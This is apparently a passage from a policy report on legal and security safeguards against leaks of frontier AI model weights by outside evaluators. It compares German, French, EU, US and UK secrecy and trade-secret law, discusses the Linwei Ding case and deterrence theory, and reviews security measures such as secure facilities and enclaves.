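The pledge has no legal effect without the warning, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Verpflichtungsgesetzes und zur Änderung des Europäische-Staatsanwaltschaft-Gesetzes* (2026). This government bill would let authorities take the pledge by live video, which would suit evaluators in other countries. The government rejected letters and telephone calls as too impersonal. Authorities should still speak to each person individually, and must provide an interpreter for anyone who does not understand German well enough.

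The Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Verpflichtungsgesetzes und zur Änderung des Europäische-Staatsanwaltschaft-Gesetzes* (2026) records that the lower house passed the bill unchanged on 9 July. The upper house, the Bundesrat, had until 25 September to respond.

Three offences in the German Criminal Code matter most for a leak:

- Section 203 punishes the disclosure of someone else's secret, including a trade secret, with up to one year in prison. The maximum is two years if the offender acted for payment, to enrich someone or to cause harm.
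- Section 204 punishes the commercial use of such a secret with up to two years.
- Section 353b allows up to five years if the disclosure endangers important public interests.

A court can impose a fine instead of prison for any of them. Prosecutors can generally pursue the first two only if the victim files a complaint, which gives the developer some of the control over enforcement that it has under a contract. Prosecution under Section 353b requires official authorisation rather than a complaint from the developer.

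Germany also uses the pledge to open confidential records to researchers. Its Code of Criminal Procedure lets researchers study personal data from criminal cases if they are officials or have formally accepted a duty of secrecy. This is a closer precedent for AI evaluators than a security clearance, because the researchers keep their own jobs and the records need not be state secrets.

However, the pledge probably does not cover an expert who works only for the Commission. The Act, as reproduced in Kunstakademie Münster's *Merkblatt über die Verpflichtung nichtbeamteter Personen* (2023), refers to people who work for an authority or another body that performs public administration tasks. German guidance is written on the assumption that these bodies belong to the German state. *Förmliche Verpflichtung nichtbeamteter Personen* applies the Act to outsiders who act as the state's "extended arm".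 In Bavaria, the body that appoints an expert must also take the expert's pledge, according to Gesetze Bayern's *VollzVerpflG*. The Commission appoints its own experts and has no evident power to bind them under a German statute.

Sections 203 and 353b of the German Criminal Code also apply to "European officials", a term the code defines to include people entrusted with carrying out tasks of the EU. An expert who evaluates a model on the Commission's behalf fits this definition well. A defence lawyer could argue that the expert only gives independent technical advice and that courts must read criminal laws narrowly. If the prosecutor won, the expert could go to prison without having received the warning that makes a German pledge valid. The Commission could easily avoid this unfairness by explaining the possible penalties before each appointment.

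### France's general offence

France punishes breaches of professional secrecy without requiring a pledge. Article 226-13 of its Penal Code applies to anyone who reveals secret information entrusted to them because of their position, profession, function or "temporary mission". The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of €15,000.

This wording seems to cover an expert working for the Commission, because an appointment to evaluate one model is a temporary mission in the ordinary sense and the article does not require the mission to come from a French authority. The prosecutor would still have to show that the expert had a duty of secrecy, and could rely on Article 339 TFEU and the implementing regulation. A French court might hesitate to be the first to apply the offence to an EU appointment.

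The French offence is simpler than the German rules but leaves a significant gap. It punishes revealing a secret, so an expert who used a developer's training method in their own company without disclosing it might not commit the offence. Section 204 of the German code is aimed at such use. Neither country wrote its secrecy offences for an asset worth billions of dollars, and one year in prison may not deter someone who expects to become rich.

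EU law already puts some pressure on member states to close such gaps. In *Commission v Greece* (1989), a case about maize imports fraudulently described as Greek, the Court of Justice held that member states must punish breaches of EU law as they punish similar breaches of national law, and that the penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The ruling could lead a government to extend its secrecy offences to the Commission's experts, but it would not allow a judge to convict an expert whose conduct was not a crime under national law at the time.

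### The Euratom clause and a possible copy for AI

Article 194 of the 1957 treaty that created Euratom imposes a lifelong duty of secrecy on officials and on anyone else who learns protected information through their duties or their public or private dealings with Euratom. Each member state must treat a breach as a violation of its own laws on state security or professional secrets. It must also prosecute an offender within its jurisdiction if another member state or the Commission requests it.

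For example, when the UK joined in 1973, it made unauthorised disclosure of classified Euratom information a crime with a maximum sentence of two years. The clause would not help with most AI models, because it protects only information covered by a formal security system. But its structure would suit the Commission's AI experts well, since it covers outsiders and prevents a government from ignoring a leak because the victim is a foreign company.

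The AI Act could not simply copy the clause in Article 194, which is part of a treaty, because the Act is a regulation that rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. Since 2009, Article 83 TFEU has given the EU a separate power to require criminal penalties if common criminal rules prove essential to an EU policy in an area it has already harmonised. The EU must use a directive to do this, and each member state then writes the rules into its own criminal code.

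The EU followed this path with insider trading in 2014, when it adopted a regulation on market abuse and a companion directive that required member states to criminalize the most serious cases. A similar directive for AI could cover anyone who deliberately discloses or exploits secrets learned during an evaluation for the Commission. The EU would have to show that such a law is essential, which may be difficult while no Article 92 evaluation has become public. The directive would not bind Denmark, which has an opt-out, and would bind Ireland only if it chose to take part. Ireland's choice would matter because OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries there.

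Even without a directive, an amendment to the AI Act could require every member state to have some penalty for leaks by AI experts, while letting each choose between administrative fines and criminal penalties. The EU's regulation on official statistics already has a similar clause, which requires member states and the Commission to take appropriate measures to prevent and punish breaches of statistical confidentiality. The amendment would be weaker than Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty, since a country could choose a small fine.

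### The confidentiality ring

The implementing regulation has separate rules for outsiders who see secrets while defending a developer. A developer facing a fine may need evidence that contains a competitor's secrets, so Article 8 provides for a confidentiality ring, a closed group of named people who may read documents that the developer may not.

The European Commission sets the terms of disclosure in a decision. The developer chooses a limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts, none of whom may be its employees, and gives the Commission their names in advance. These experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, electronically or at the Commission's premises. They may use what they learn only for the case or related proceedings under the AI Act, and may not share it with anyone who has not signed the terms, including the developer that pays them.

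Within a week of getting access, members of the ring can ask the Commission for a redacted version of a document that the developer may see, or for permission to add another named expert to the ring. If the company that supplied the document objects, the Commission decides. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the ring if disclosure would probably do more harm to its owner than good to the defence.

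Article 9 prevents companies from labelling everything a secret. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its claim to secrecy for each document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If the company does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim after giving the company a week to object.

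The ring would be a good template for evaluators who need to examine one developer's model without revealing its secrets to another developer. It limits access to named individuals and a stated purpose, and it lets a public body decide disputes. But the regulation sets no penalty for a member who breaks the terms. A bar association could disbar a lawyer who did so, but machine-learning engineers have no professional body that can stop them from working.

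## Criminal law that already covers theft of model weights

An evaluator who sold a model's weights in the United States could already go to prison, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime whether or not the thief has taken an oath. Congress aimed the main law, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, at people who steal for money or for a foreign state. It is much weaker against someone who gives the weights away or loses them, so a new offence for sworn evaluators would be most useful in cases like these.

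### The Economic Espionage Act

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, contains two main offences. Each covers anyone who knowingly steals a trade secret, copies or sends it without authorisation, or accepts it knowing that someone stole it. Both also cover attempts and conspiracies. The offences differ mainly in what a prosecutor must prove about the defendant's purpose.

| | Section 1831, economic espionage | Section 1832, theft of trade secrets |
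|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone except the owner, economically |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intends it or knows of it | Intends it |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The defendant intends it or knows of it |
| Link to commerce | No proof needed | The secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce |
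| Maximum for a person | 15 years in prison, a $5 million fine, or both | 10 years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Maximum for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, such as a state-owned company. The value of a secret includes the research costs the organisation avoided by stealing it. If a rival bought stolen weights that would have cost it $1 billion to develop, its fine could reach $3 billion.

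The words "intended for use" matter for unreleased models. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied source code from a Goldman Sachs trading system. Section 1832 then covered only products made for the market or already on it, and Goldman did not plan to sell the system. Congress widened the section that December. It now clearly covers a model awaiting release. Its coverage of a model built purely for internal research is less certain, although a prosecutor could argue that the model relates to the services the research supports.

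### Why weights can be a trade secret

Under the Act's definition in section 1839, a trade secret can be almost any business, scientific or technical information, including computer code. It must derive economic value from being unknown to competitors and hard for them to work out by proper means. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

The weights of a closed frontier model fit this definition well. Competitors can query the model or train another model to imitate its answers, but neither gives them the original weights. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download are not secret.

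A developer can admit outsiders without losing this protection, as long as the outsiders have a duty to keep the secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that a company loses its rights in a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to protect it. An NDA creates such an obligation, and a statute requiring secrecy probably would too.

The measures only need to be reasonable, so a leak does not prove that they were inadequate. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows what prosecutors rely on. It describes badge-controlled buildings, two-factor authentication, a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers, and confidentiality agreements and training for every employee. Google also restricted the most sensitive files to employees whose work related to them. If a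 developer gave evaluators free access to its servers with fewer controls than it applied to its own staff, a defendant could more easily argue that its measures were not reasonable. If the European Commission had ordered the developer to switch off its logs, the developer could fairly reply that it had no choice.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, so he had permission to see confidential information about them. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described technology for training and running large models: the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them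 work together, and a custom network card. None of the seven categories of trade secret in the case included a model's weights.

Google caught Ding partly by luck. In December 2023 it noticed him uploading more files to a second account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up, Zhisuan. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China.

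Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His defence relied heavily on the argument that the documents were not legally trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after an 11-day trial. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

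Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria read section 1831 broadly, ruling that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended or knew when he took the files. On 20 August Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, acquitting Ding of all seven counts because the evidence did not show that, during the uploads, he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

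The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge rejected a sentence without prison because of the seriousness of the offence and the need for deterrence. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. The Mint article and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) give the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.

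The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan.

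The acquittal matters for evaluators because it separates the copying from what the person later decides to do. If an evaluator copied a model's weights out of curiosity and began looking for a foreign buyer six months later, the copying would not be economic espionage under Chhabria's reasoning. Section 1831 would cover sending the weights to a foreign government as a separate act, but by then that government would already have them.

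Prosecutors have struggled with this offence in other cases too. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and cannot bring the charges again (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). But prosecutors sometimes succeed. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) reports a 20-year sentence for Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, and two years for Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer who took turbine designs. Xu's link to a foreign government was much plainer than Ding's, because Xu worked for one.

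### Other AI cases of 2025 and 2026

No prosecution for stealing a frontier model's weights seems to have received wide coverage in 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The cases that made the news involve other AI industry secrets.

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in San Jose indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal secrets about computer processors from Google and other companies. According to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*, prosecutors allege that one of them, Samaneh Ghandali, lost her access to Google's systems in August 2023 and signed a statement that she had not shared its confidential information. She and her husband then allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of computer screens, which left no file transfer to detect. A frontier model has far too many weights to steal this way, but an evaluator could easily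 photograph a page on how a developer trains its models.

The charge can depend on how someone tries to get a secret. Recording a private conversation, for example, can be a crime even if nobody mentions a trade secret. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of intercepting oral communications (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors claim that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology (Atkins, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, 2026).

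Companies also sue over stolen secrets. Elon Musk's xAI is suing a former engineer, claiming that he stole secrets about its chatbot Grok before selling millions of dollars' worth of stock and joining a competitor. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports around 1,500 federal trade secret cases filed in 2025, a fifth more than the year before.

### Computer crime and authorised access

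The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, does not require a prosecutor to prove that a stolen file was a trade secret. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally obtains information from a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A first offence usually carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain or took information worth more than $5,000.

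In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court made the Act very hard to use against insiders. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money in an FBI sting to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had access to the database, but his department's rules let him use it only for police work. The Court overturned his conviction six to three. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not when they open permitted ones for a forbidden reason. The majority feared that the government's broader reading would criminalise employees who break company policy by checking the news on a work computer.

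An evaluator with permission to open a folder of model weights is in much the same position as Van Buren. If the contract allows access "for testing only", an evaluator who copies the files to sell them has broken the contract and probably violated section 1832, but probably not the CFAA. The indictment against Ding, who also had authorised access, contains no computer fraud count.

The Act still covers an evaluator who opens more than they are permitted to. Someone with permission only to query a model would commit a crime by using an engineer's password to reach the weights, as would someone who gets back into the system after the developer has ended their access. The law is less clear if the developer forgets to lock a folder and relies on a written rule that evaluators must stay out, because the Court expressly left open whether a contract or policy can bar access under the Act without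 a technical barrier.

Developers can therefore keep some of the Act's protection through the way they set up access. They could let an evaluator run experiments on the weights through a program that blocks exports, and keep the files behind a separate login. The law would treat an evaluator who got past that login as a hacker. This setup would also protect the weights better than a legal threat alone. However, it is impractical for the few people who have to manage the files, such as the systems administrators of an evaluation firm that holds its own copy.

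The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* lists wire fraud among the other charges that prosecutors can often bring against people who steal trade secrets. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications. The maximum sentence is generally 20 years, twice that of section 1832. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential information can be property for this purpose. The charge would suit an evaluator who promised secrecy while planning to sell the weights.

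### The UK's foreign-power condition

The UK's National Security Act 2023 created an offence much like section 1831. Under section 2, a person commits a crime by obtaining, copying, keeping or disclosing a trade secret without authorisation if they know, or ought reasonably to know, that they lack it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. But the offence applies only if the conduct meets the "foreign power condition", which it can do in two ways:

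- The person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power, for instance under its direction or with its money, and knows this or ought reasonably to know it.
- The person intends to benefit a foreign power.

The words "ought reasonably to know" make the British offence easier to prove in some cases. Suppose a firm posing as a consultancy offers an evaluator a huge fee for a model's weights and asks for delivery to an embassy address. A US prosecutor would need to show that the evaluator knew or intended that this would benefit a foreign government. A British prosecutor could instead show that a reasonable person with the same information would have realised that a foreign government was paying.

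Section 2 also depends less on the developer's security. The information must be of a kind that its owner could reasonably be expected to protect, whether or not the owner did so. Prosecutors could therefore still bring a case over stolen weights if the developer had been careless with them.

Where no foreign power is involved, British criminal law has no general offence of stealing a trade secret. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), the court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the confidential information in it, because information is not property under the Theft Act. A prosecutor might instead use the Fraud Act 2006, which allows up to ten years in prison for dishonestly abusing a position in which one is expected to protect, or not act against, another's financial interests. It is debatable whether an independent evaluator holds such a position towards the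 developer, since the evaluator's report may seriously harm the developer's finances.

### Four kinds of leak

How these laws apply to an evaluator depends heavily on where the weights go. The table assumes that the evaluator had permission to open the files and is subject to the law in question.

| Leak | Economic Espionage Act | CFAA | National Security Act, section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to a rival company | Section 1832 | Unlikely | No, unless the sale meets the foreign power condition |
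| Passed to a foreign state | Section 1831, if the prosecutor can prove intent or knowledge | Unlikely | Yes |
| Published on principle | Doubtful | Unlikely | No, unless the evaluator intends to benefit a foreign power |
| Lost through carelessness | No | No | No |

US law is strongest when an evaluator sells the weights to a rival. The payment is good evidence of an economic purpose, and the evaluator could hardly deny knowing that the sale would hurt the developer. The buyer is guilty too if it knows how the evaluator got the files. A new offence would add little in the US except a simpler trial, but it would add much more in Britain, where prosecutors would otherwise have to rely on a strained reading of the Fraud Act.

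Passing weights to a foreign state, an offence under section 1831, is a more serious crime, but it is harder to prove if the state uses a company as a front. Ding's prosecutors were able to fall back on section 1832, which does not require a link to a government, because he stood to make money from what he took. An evaluator who helped a foreign state for ideological reasons, and expected nobody to profit, might escape section 1832, leaving prosecutors with only section 1831.

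The biggest gap concerns an evaluator who publishes the weights on principle, perhaps because they think no company should control such a powerful model. Section 1832 requires an intent to convert the secret to someone's economic benefit. The evaluator could say they wanted to inform the public, not to enrich anyone. A prosecutor could answer that companies would obviously use free weights to make money, but foreseeing a benefit is not quite the same as intending it.

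Section 1831 might apply to someone who posts model weights publicly, because it covers a person who knows that a foreign government will benefit, even if that is not the person's aim. Anyone who posts the weights of a model with strong cyberattack skills can guess that foreign intelligence services will download them. After the Ding acquittal, though, a court might well require more than a guess about what unnamed governments would do.

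Copyright law offers another possible charge. Federal law makes it a crime to wilfully put someone else's copyrighted computer program online before its commercial release, if the offender knew or should have known that release was planned. The maximum sentence is three years in prison when there is no commercial motive. But copyright protects only works by human authors, and a training process sets a model's weights automatically, so developers may not own a copyright in them.

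An evaluator who loses the weights through carelessness, such as by leaving a drive on a train or storing the files on a server with a weak password, commits none of these crimes. Both US trade secret offences require a person to act knowingly, and the British one applies only if a foreign power is involved. The developer could sue the evaluator, but a small nonprofit could not pay for the loss.

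### What a status-based offence would catch

An offence based on sworn status could apply regardless of motive. The prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant held the status, obtained protected information through it, and knowingly disclosed it without authorisation. Someone who published weights on principle or gave them to a friend would be guilty. 18 U.S.C. 1905 already works in a broadly similar way for government staff.

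The law could also name what it protects. Prosecutors had to persuade Ding's jury that each of seven groups of documents contained trade secrets. If a statute listed "the weights of an unreleased frontier model", a defendant could not avoid conviction by attacking the developer's security or disputing the weights' commercial value. Information about training methods would be harder to list, and a judge would still have to decide whether a particular page was secret.

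The most valuable addition to these laws would be an offence of copying weights without authorisation. Today an evaluator who takes the weights home to finish an experiment probably commits no trade secret offence, because they do not intend anyone to profit. The copy is still dangerous, because someone could steal it or the evaluator could change their mind. Ding's files sat in his personal account for months before Google found them. If unauthorised copying alone were an offence, the police could act before the weights reached anyone else, without proof of what the person planned to do with them.

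Whether to punish carelessness is harder to decide. Some secrecy laws punish it. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a British civil servant or government contractor who fails to take reasonable care of certain secret documents can go to prison for up to three months. In the United States, a person entrusted with national defence information who loses it through gross negligence faces up to ten years. But evaluators work with complicated computer systems in which honest people make mistakes, and few would volunteer if they could go to prison for misconfiguring a server. A law could instead punish knowing breaches of a few clear security rules, such as a ban on taking weights off the premises, and leave accidents to the licensing authority.

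An offence this broad also drops the intent requirement that protects people who mean no harm. An engineer whose laptop automatically backs up a folder containing the weights has made an unauthorised copy. The law should therefore require proof that the person knew they were copying the weights and knew they had no permission. It would also need exceptions for reporting dangers and crimes, but these would rarely have to cover the weights themselves, because an evaluator can warn the authorities about a model without publishing it.

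## Which penalties could deter a leak of weights

A new offence would protect a model only if the threat of punishment changed what evaluators do. The standard theory of deterrence treats a potential offender as someone who weighs the likely cost of an offence against its benefit, an approach that the economist Gary Becker set out formally in 1968. In its simplest form, a threat deters someone if:

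p × S > G

Here p is the chance of punishment as that person sees it, S is how bad the punishment would be for them, and G is what they would gain from the offence.

Suppose a rival company offers an evaluator $5 million for a model's weights. Suppose also that the evaluator sees a 10% chance of a ten-year prison sentence and would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison. The expected penalty is then equivalent to 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, which is too little to deter the sale. Doubling the sentence would raise it to only $2 million. At a 10% risk, the sentence would have to exceed 50 years to outweigh the bribe, but a ten-year sentence would be enough if the risk rose above 50%.

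An evaluator who leaks weights will be punished only if someone notices the leak, traces it to the evaluator and proves the case in court. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the chance of punishment is 12.5%. A developer that keeps no record of who opened a file makes a leak harder to trace, which weakens the deterrent effect of every penalty.

### Evidence on certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has exactly the same effect as doubling its severity. Studies of real offenders suggest that the chance matters more. In *Deterrence*, Nagin, a professor of public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that the certainty of getting caught is a more effective deterrent than the severity of what follows. He bases his view of prison sentences on five studies that he finds convincing:

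- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue fines.
- Under California's "three strikes" law, people whose next serious conviction could bring 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably when people turned 18 and faced the harsher adult courts.
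- In a national survey, young men thought they were more likely to go to jail for car theft once they reached adulthood, by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

Nagin thinks the certainty that matters is that of getting caught, because people who are arrested can lose their reputation, friends and job whatever the court decides. The young men in the survey carried on despite seeing a higher risk of jail, which is a separate risk, so the result doesn't contradict his claim. This could apply strongly to evaluators, who work in a small field where everyone would soon hear about a leak.

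Other reviews also rank certainty above severity. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) describes the certainty of being caught as "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. Tyler (2024) puts likelihood first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, because an offender always benefits from paying a fine later but may prefer to get a prison sentence over with.

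These findings need care when applied to model weights, because none of the five studies looked at professionals who handle secrets, and Durlauf and Nagin call their own similar conclusions tentative. An engineer who spends weeks planning a theft may think harder about the sentence than a teenager who steals a car, and may also be better at hiding the evidence. The studies also mostly tested increases in existing penalties. Nagin reads them as showing diminishing returns, with the first months of a sentence deterring much more than an eleventh year. A short sentence for an act that isn't yet a crime, such as copying weights without permission, might therefore deter more than a longer maximum for theft.

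### The careless leaker

An evaluator who stores weights on a badly protected server doesn't expect a leak and saves only a little time by skipping a security step. A small penalty can outweigh that gain if it is likely enough. Losing access for a week after a failed spot check would probably change more habits than a remote risk of prison.

The threat of prison could make careless leaks worse, because someone who loses a drive and fears prosecution has a reason to say nothing, while the developer needs to know within hours. Personal fines have the same drawback to a lesser degree. Sanctions on the employer should work better, because the employer buys the equipment, trains the staff and decides how much time they have for security. UK AISI published an update in October 2026 on security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained, so even a well-funded government evaluator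 has had room to improve.

### The principled leaker

Some people would publish weights not for money but because they think the public should have them, and they may already expect to be caught. Edward Snowden named himself publicly within days of the first articles based on the documents he took. Better detection would do little to deter someone like him, since the chance of punishment is already close to 100%.

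Prison might still deter people with the same beliefs but less determination. Fines and loss of status would matter less to someone who has decided to sacrifice a career. A sanction on the employer could deter more than its size suggests, because an evaluator who cares about AI safety may not want their colleagues to lose access to every model. But it would be unfair to close a careful organisation because one employee deceived it, so the sanction should depend on whether the organisation's controls were adequate.

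A lawful way to report a danger would remove the motive to leak in some cases, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects in principle to keeping weights secret.

### The bribed leaker

The formula fits this person best, because the gain is a sum of money. Fines add little deterrence once they exceed what the person owns, but a court can also confiscate the bribe, which removes the gain if the person is caught. Prison also deters, but as the $5 million example shows, a longer sentence adds little when the thief expects to go undetected.

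Even certain loss of status couldn't by itself outweigh a $5 million bribe for someone who expects to earn $3 million over the rest of a career in the field. Sanctions on the employer matter mainly because they encourage it to stop any one person from copying a model alone. Action against the buyer would also help, since a company that can't safely use stolen weights has less reason to pay for them.

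### The leaker a state coerces or directs

A state could cause a leak of weights by threatening an evaluator's family or by placing its own agent in an evaluation team. Penalties affect a coerced evaluator and a planted agent differently.

Few penalties could deter an evaluator who is being coerced with threats to a parent or child. A prison term would seem less serious than harm to that relative, and fines or loss of status would seem trivial. The evaluator needs a safe way to ask for help, and won't report the threat if doing so means losing their job or facing charges. A law could guarantee that evaluators who report coercion before handing anything over keep their status and pay, even if they have to stop working with weights for a while.

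An agent of a foreign state may have been promised money and a home abroad. If the agent can leave the country before anyone notices the theft, the expected prison sentence is close to zero. Early detection can stop the copying or the escape. Sanctions on the agent's employer are less likely to deter the agent, who may have no loyalty to it. Sanctions on the companies that receive the weights would harm the foreign state, but a government that considers the model strategically important may accept that harm.

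### A worked example

A simple formula estimates how much a developer can expect to lose to leaks by evaluators:

expected annual loss = number of evaluators × yearly chance of a leak per evaluator × cost of a leak

Suppose 200 evaluators can reach the weights, each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, and a leak costs $1 billion. The expected loss is 200 × 0.001 × $1 billion, or $200 million a year, with a leak about once every five years on average.

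The table divides this loss among the four kinds of leaker and shows three possible changes. All figures are hypothetical and in millions of dollars a year.

| Leaker | Starting point | Sentence doubles | Detection doubles | Weights stay in a secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 80 | 80 | 64 | 8 |
| Principled | 20 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Bribed | 60 | 54 | 36 | 12 |
| Coerced or directed by a state | 40 | 40 | 32 | 16 |
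| Total | 200 | 192 | 144 | 40 |

The longer sentence is assumed to reduce principled and bribed leaks by 10% and to have no effect on careless or state leaks. Better detection reduces principled and bribed leaks by 40%, and careless and state leaks by 20%. The facility reduces careless leaks by 90%, principled and bribed leaks by 80%, and state leaks by 60%. Nagin's findings support the assumption that better detection deters more than a longer sentence, but no study provides these percentages.

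The ranking doesn't depend much on these assumptions. Even if the longer sentence stopped every principled and bribed leak, careless and state leaks would still cost $120 million a year, three times the total with the facility. If a leak cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, every figure would be ten times larger and the order would stay the same. A developer should prefer to do without the facility only if it were far less effective than assumed or cost more than about $160 million a year to run.

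The number of evaluators also matters, because the purpose of a legal status is to let more people in. Admitting 1,000 evaluators instead of 200 would raise the expected loss from $200 million to $1 billion a year without the facility, but the loss would stay at $200 million if the facility were in place.

### Making a leak harder and easier to notice

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, describes what such a facility would have to withstand. Its five security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers:

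1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who look for easy targets
3. criminal gangs and dishonest insiders
4. most operations by leading state hackers
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

A dishonest evaluator is a level 3 problem, at least when working alone. Penalties on evaluators would do almost nothing to deter attackers at the top two levels who work from abroad and never need an insider. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access to the weights, and limiting what can leave through those systems' connections.

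The size of a model helps with the last of these. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the facility lets out no more than one gigabyte of data a day. Copying the whole model would take 1,000 days, which gives the developer almost three years to notice. The limit also works against people whom the threat of prison would not deter.

Hurel and colleagues found that decisions on outside evaluators' access remain ad hoc and that the field still needs agreed standards for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking it. They held three workshops with developers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts from October to December 2025, and drew on 39 experts in all. An account that stays open after a project ends is a risk with every kind of access, and the researchers describe access to the computers that run a model as the hardest to detect and revoke. These findings are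 expert judgements rather than counts of actual thefts, and the researchers call their risk ratings indicative.

Gaps like these weaken deterrence. If nobody checks whether a former evaluator's password still works, the evaluator has little reason to fear detection. Linwei Ding's first uploads at Google went unnoticed for 19 months. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, a checklist for ending each person's access, searches for dormant accounts, reviews of recorded sessions, and work environments that prevent evaluators from exporting files. Most of these measures are routine in computer security, and a licensing authority could inspect them without understanding how the model works.

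### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could keep the weights away from evaluators. It is a protected area inside a computer's processor, designed so that even the computer's operator can't read its contents. The processor can also produce a signed record of the software it is running, a process called attestation, which lets outsiders check the software against the version they approved.

Enclaves address what *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The evaluator needs to run the model without revealing the test questions to the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass. A sworn duty of secrecy binds only the evaluator, so it doesn't protect the questions.

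UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the approach in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the steps in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each side first uploaded its private material to its own server and published a made-up version of it. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the test. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the real model and questions were sent to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

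The whole process took 28 minutes, and all but 71 seconds went on writing, reviewing and approving the test. Two organisations could therefore agree on a test quickly, at least when everyone was on the same call. But the test used public stand-ins for a secret model and a private dataset. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the dataset was five rows of biology questions.

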